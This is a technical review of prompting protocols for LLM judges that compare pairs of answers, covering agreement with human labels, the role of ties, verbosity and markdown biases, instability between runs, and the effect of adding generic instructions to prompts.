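> Analyse the two answers step by step. Score each from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. Then give your verdict: A, B or TIE.

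The judge chooses the verdict itself, so the verdict can depart from the scores. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human label on MT-Bench, in percent. (The rates follow from the published kappas and verdict counts.)

| Judge | Plain | Swapped | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.7 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 |
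| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 |

The combined protocol added 11.5 points for Claude and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but made almost no difference for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rubric alone changed agreement by at most about 2 points. Claude gained most from reasoning, while Flash and Llama gained most from swapping the answer order.

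Soumik emphasises that Flash, a mid-priced model, outperformed Claude at roughly $0.001 per comparison instead of $0.015. Flash led by only six pairs out of 400, so the data support the claim that it did about as well for much less money, but not that it is the better judge.

### How ties produce the gains

People called a tie on 24% of these pairs, so a judge that never calls ties can agree with them on at most 76%. With the plain prompt, every judge except Claude called ties on only 3% to 4% of pairs. A protocol that produces more ties could therefore raise agreement.

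Swapping worked this way for Llama, raising its number of ties from 14 to 67. In total, 26 verdicts became correct and 14 became wrong, a net gain of 12 pairs. But more ties help only when a tie is the correct verdict. The combined protocol raised GPT-4o's ties from 14 to 83, yet its agreement improved by only three pairs.

Claude had the opposite problem. With the plain prompt it called 98 ties, almost exactly as many as people did, but at most 47 of them were on pairs that people also called ties. Claude called only 14 ties with the reasoning prompt, so at most 14 of its correct ties could have stayed correct, and only 33 verdicts of any kind went from correct to wrong.

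Swapping the answer order added 33 ties to Claude's plain verdicts, and the combined protocol produced 36 more ties than reasoning alone. Claude's verdicts in the two orders therefore seem to have conflicted about equally often with either prompt. Its large gain came mainly from choosing a winner where it had previously called a tie.

### The same experiment run twice

The first version of Soumik's paper contains results from an earlier run. That run apparently used the same 400 pairs, since the counts of human labels are identical. The table shows how many points the combined protocol added in each run.

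| Judge | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +11.2 | +11.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.8 | +4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.3 | +7.5 |
| GPT-4o | +2.8 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.3 | −0.5 |

Claude's gain and Llama's smaller one both recurred almost exactly. Flash's combined result rose from 65.3% in the first run to 71.0%, the highest score in the study. Swapping was also unstable for Gemini 2.5 Pro, adding 4.6 points in the first version, which recommended it for that model, but only 0.7 in the revision.

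Chance may not be the only cause. Soumik accessed the Gemini models and GPT-4o through names that point to whichever version is current, so those models may have changed between runs. Claude had a fixed version number. A developer who tunes a protocol for one model could lose the gain in the same way if the provider silently updates that model.

The revised paper is inconsistent about how many gains remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It reports three in some places and two in others because it uses two statistical tests. With 20 comparisons, the Holm–Bonferroni method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and the third with 0.05/18 (about 0.0028), stopping at the first failure. The third result is Claude's gain from reasoning. A regression over all five prompts gives p = 0.0009, which passes, while a test that uses only the pairs whose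 correctness changed gives p = 0.004, which fails. The combined gains for Claude and Flash pass under both tests.

A true gain of less than 4 or 5 points would usually go undetected with 400 pairs, so the results for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro don't rule out a small benefit. The uncertainty is probably larger than calculated, because MT-Bench has only 80 questions and many pairs share a question.

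Human disagreement also makes further gains hard to interpret. In the original MT-Bench data, two human voters agreed in only 63% of cases with ties included. A judge that agrees with human voters in 70% of cases exceeds that rate, which is possible because it can predict the typical voter's choice better than another individual does.

### The reversal on LLMBar

On LLMBar, swapping lowered all five judges' accuracy, with GPT-4o falling from 73.4% to 62.3%. Reasoning raised accuracy for all five, by 1.5 to 13.0 points. Claude gained the most, rising from 74.0% to 87.0%.

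Both results depend on Soumik's rule that a tie counts as an error, which makes swapping cost half the flip rate f on average. If GPT-4o calls no ties of its own, this explains the whole loss when

f = 2 × (0.734 − 0.623) = 0.222

or 22% of pairs. The paper gives no tie counts for LLMBar, but this share is plausible, since swapping raised GPT-4o's tie rate on MT-Bench from 3.5% to 21%. In that case the judge would be right on 80% of the pairs where it gave a consistent verdict, and swapping would have done no harm except to the score. If the tie share were 15%, half credit for ties would bring the swapped accuracy to 69.8%, leaving about 4 points unexplained.

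Soumik argues against half credit because most users of a judge need a definite verdict. But those users have to break the ties somehow, and even a coin flip would get about half of them right.

Claude's gain from reasoning may also be smaller than it looks, because reasoning made Claude call far fewer ties on MT-Bench. If it called ties on 20% of LLMBar pairs with the plain prompt and 4% with reasoning, then giving half credit for ties would make its accuracy 84% and 89%, a gain of 5 points instead of 13. Those 5 points would still be useful, but the other 8 would come from calling fewer ties.

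### Effects on other biases

A judge can come to agree with people more often while one of its biases stays the same or grows. The table shows signed bias scores on the pairs built to deserve a tie. A positive score means the judge favours markdown or the longer answer.

| Judge | Markdown, plain | Length, plain | Length, reasoning | Length, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
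| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |

No protocol reduced verbosity bias in all five judges. The combined protocol shifted four of them towards longer answers, and GPT-4o went from nearly neutral to clearly preferring them. Two of the rubric's criteria, completeness and depth of reasoning, could reward a longer answer, but the rubric can't be the only cause, because reasoning alone had a similar effect on GPT-4o. With 50 pairs, shifts of 0.1 could easily be due to chance.

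The length pairs are also flawed, because in 16 of the 50 the text meant to be longer came out shorter than the original. The paper's first version scored verdicts by place in the prompt instead of by length. If both versions used the same verdicts, comparing their scores separates these 16 pairs from the other 34. On that assumption, Claude, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama chose the longer answer, which was the original, in all 16 failed expansions when given the plain prompt. Their scores on the 34 real expansions were about −0.65, +0.12 and +0.18. A failed expansion may be a poor answer that breaks off early, which a judge should reject, so Llama's overall score of +0.44 probably overstates its bias toward longer answers.

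As a check, Soumik added 25 pairs, each with a good answer and a copy that a program had cut to about 40% of its length. With the plain prompt, the judges preferred the complete answer in 88% to 100% of pairs. With the combined protocol, Llama rose from 88% to 100% and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 100% to 88%, a change of three pairs for each.

Style bias was the strongest bias measured, and the protocols did little to reduce it. Reasoning lowered Claude's bias score only from 0.68 to 0.49. The topic mattered more than the protocol. On mathematics, Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the markdown version every time, while on creative writing Claude had no preference and GPT-4o leaned towards plain prose (−0.45). Headings and lists may help readers of technical answers, so part of the preference for markdown could be legitimate.

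The human check on that point is weak because it relied on two annotators, one of them Soumik, who agreed on only 53% of the 30 pairs. Soumik excluded a third volunteer's answers because that person picked the first response all 30 times. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Pro's markdown rate of 97% is far above any rate consistent with the small human sample. Removing the formatting before judging, which Soumik recommends for technical questions, addresses the bias more directly than any of the five prompts.

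Position bias was at most 0.04 on identical answers, which Soumik calls negligible. But on MT-Bench, swapping the answers under the plain prompt added 33 to 69 ties per judge. Order therefore still affected verdicts on ordinary pairs, although some of these ties come from randomness or from a win in one order and a tie in the other. All five judges are at least a generation old, and the best models in the CALM rerun changed far fewer verdicts.

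### References and other protocols on 25 judges

Soumik also implemented a prompt with a reference answer, but the paper reports no results for it. *REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) fills this gap with a larger comparison of 15 protocols, using 25 open models on LLMBar, MT-Bench and InstruSum. Every pair has a winner, the judge must choose one answer, and accuracy is averaged over both answer orders, so ties cannot distort the results. The table shows average accuracy for some of the protocols, in percent.

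| Protocol | LLMBar, natural | LLMBar, adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 74.7 | 53.5 | 70.7 | 66.0 |
| Reasoning first | 73.6 | 53.6 | 70.2 | 64.9 |
| Judge writes its own criteria | 75.8 | 56.2 | 70.7 | 65.7 |
| Judge writes its own reference | 76.2 | 57.5 | 69.4 | 65.2 |
| Own criteria and own reference | 76.6 | 58.3 | 70.0 | 65.6 |
| Reference from GPT-4o | 76.7 | 58.0 | 70.1 | 66.0 |
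| Judge reconciles both orders | 75.6 | 54.4 | 70.8 | 66.2 |
| General qualities, one call each | 77.1 | 42.3 | 72.5 | 62.3 |

References helped on LLMBar but made no difference or did slight harm elsewhere, as in the tests described earlier. Combining protocols added less than the sum of their separate gains. Averaged over the four datasets, criteria and references each added 0.9 points, and using both together added 1.4.

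Asking judges to reason first slightly lowered the average, which seems to contradict Soumik's results on LLMBar. Judges here had no tie option, so reasoning couldn't help by making them more decisive, which may explain part of the difference. Many of the 25 models are also small, and several score close to chance with any prompt.

The last row shows one bias replacing another. Judges that assessed general qualities one at a time before deciding had the best result of all 15 protocols on MT-Bench, but fell 11 points below the plain prompt on the adversarial pairs. The worse answer in those pairs often reads better, so a judge that first credits it for qualities such as fluency is more likely to choose it.

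Instead of applying the tie rule, the judge can reconcile the two orders by reviewing its conflicting analyses and making a final decision. Liu and colleagues found that this made verdicts much more consistent across orders but raised average accuracy by only 0.6 points.

The best protocol also depended on the judge. PrePair, which critiques each answer separately before comparing them, had the highest average over all 25 models, at 67.9% against 66.2% for the plain prompt. But it ranked seventh when Liu and colleagues paired each protocol with its best judge on each dataset. There, the plain prompt averaged 84.8%, reasoning first 85.2%, PrePair 85.8% and the judge's own reference 86.9%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best judges after seeing the results.

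Choosing the best protocol for each dataset tended to help weaker models more. It added 9.4 points on average for Mistral 7B and 3.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. Picking the best of 14 alternatives inflates both numbers, probably more for Mistral 7B, whose results vary more.

### Whether adding instructions is safe

It is tempting to add every recommended instruction to one prompt. Liu and colleagues tested three long prompts from well-known benchmarks, which include detailed evaluation plans and output formats, against the short plain prompt. With GPT-4o as the judge, accuracy in percent was:

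| Prompt | LLMBar, natural | LLMBar, adversarial | InstruSum | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 97.5 | 84.5 | 81.3 | 79.8 |
| Arena-Hard | 94.5 | 78.8 | 75.4 | 83.2 |
| WildBench | 95.5 | 75.5 | 73.7 | 84.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 94.0 | 70.2 | 76.5 | 83.7 |

On MT-Bench, the long prompts agreed with voters 3 to 4 points more than the plain prompt did, but they did worse on every other benchmark, by up to 14 points. A developer who tested only on MT-Bench would have adopted any of them. The comparison somewhat favours the plain prompt, because the team that built LLMBar wrote that prompt, but it also did better on InstruSum, which other researchers built.

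Specific additions have worked better than general ones. *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2* (Lail, 2026) found that adding criteria for the type of task raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 3.0 points at almost no extra cost. Combining several scores for each answer added 9.8 points at five times the cost, and the two together reached 83.6% accuracy. Some of the gain from combining scores may come from breaking ties between whole-number scores, as in the scoring studies above.

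*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* isolates the effect of general instructions in ordinary applications, not in judges. Two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, did three tasks with 30 cases each: extracting data in a strict format, answering from supplied documents with citations, and following instructions about form. The prompt was either plain or had one of four additions: a short reminder to follow instructions, a set of generic rules, a full "improved" system prompt, or general guidance worded to avoid conflicting with the task. The table shows how many of the 30 cases passed every check.

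| Model and task | Plain | Reminder | Generic rules | Full prompt | Non-conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, extraction | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama, cited answers | 19 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama, instructions | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen, extraction | 4 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen, cited answers | 26 | 24 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen, instructions | 20 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

The same generic rules raised Qwen's extraction from 4 cases to 22 and cut its cited answers from 26 to 9. Llama's results on cited answers improved slightly with those rules but worsened with the full prompt. Even the guidance written to avoid conflicts lowered both models' results on cited answers. Most of the smaller differences could be chance, with 30 cases and one run each, but the fall from 26 to 9 is too large for that. The checks only detect citation markers and expected terms, so they don't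 show whether the answers became less truthful.

The long benchmark prompts had the same kind of mixed effect on GPT-4o as a judge, even though larger models may cope better with extra instructions and judging is a different task. A developer who adds an instruction to a judging prompt should therefore retest the prompt on at least two sets of labelled pairs, one labelled with people's preferences and one in which the more attractive answer is wrong.
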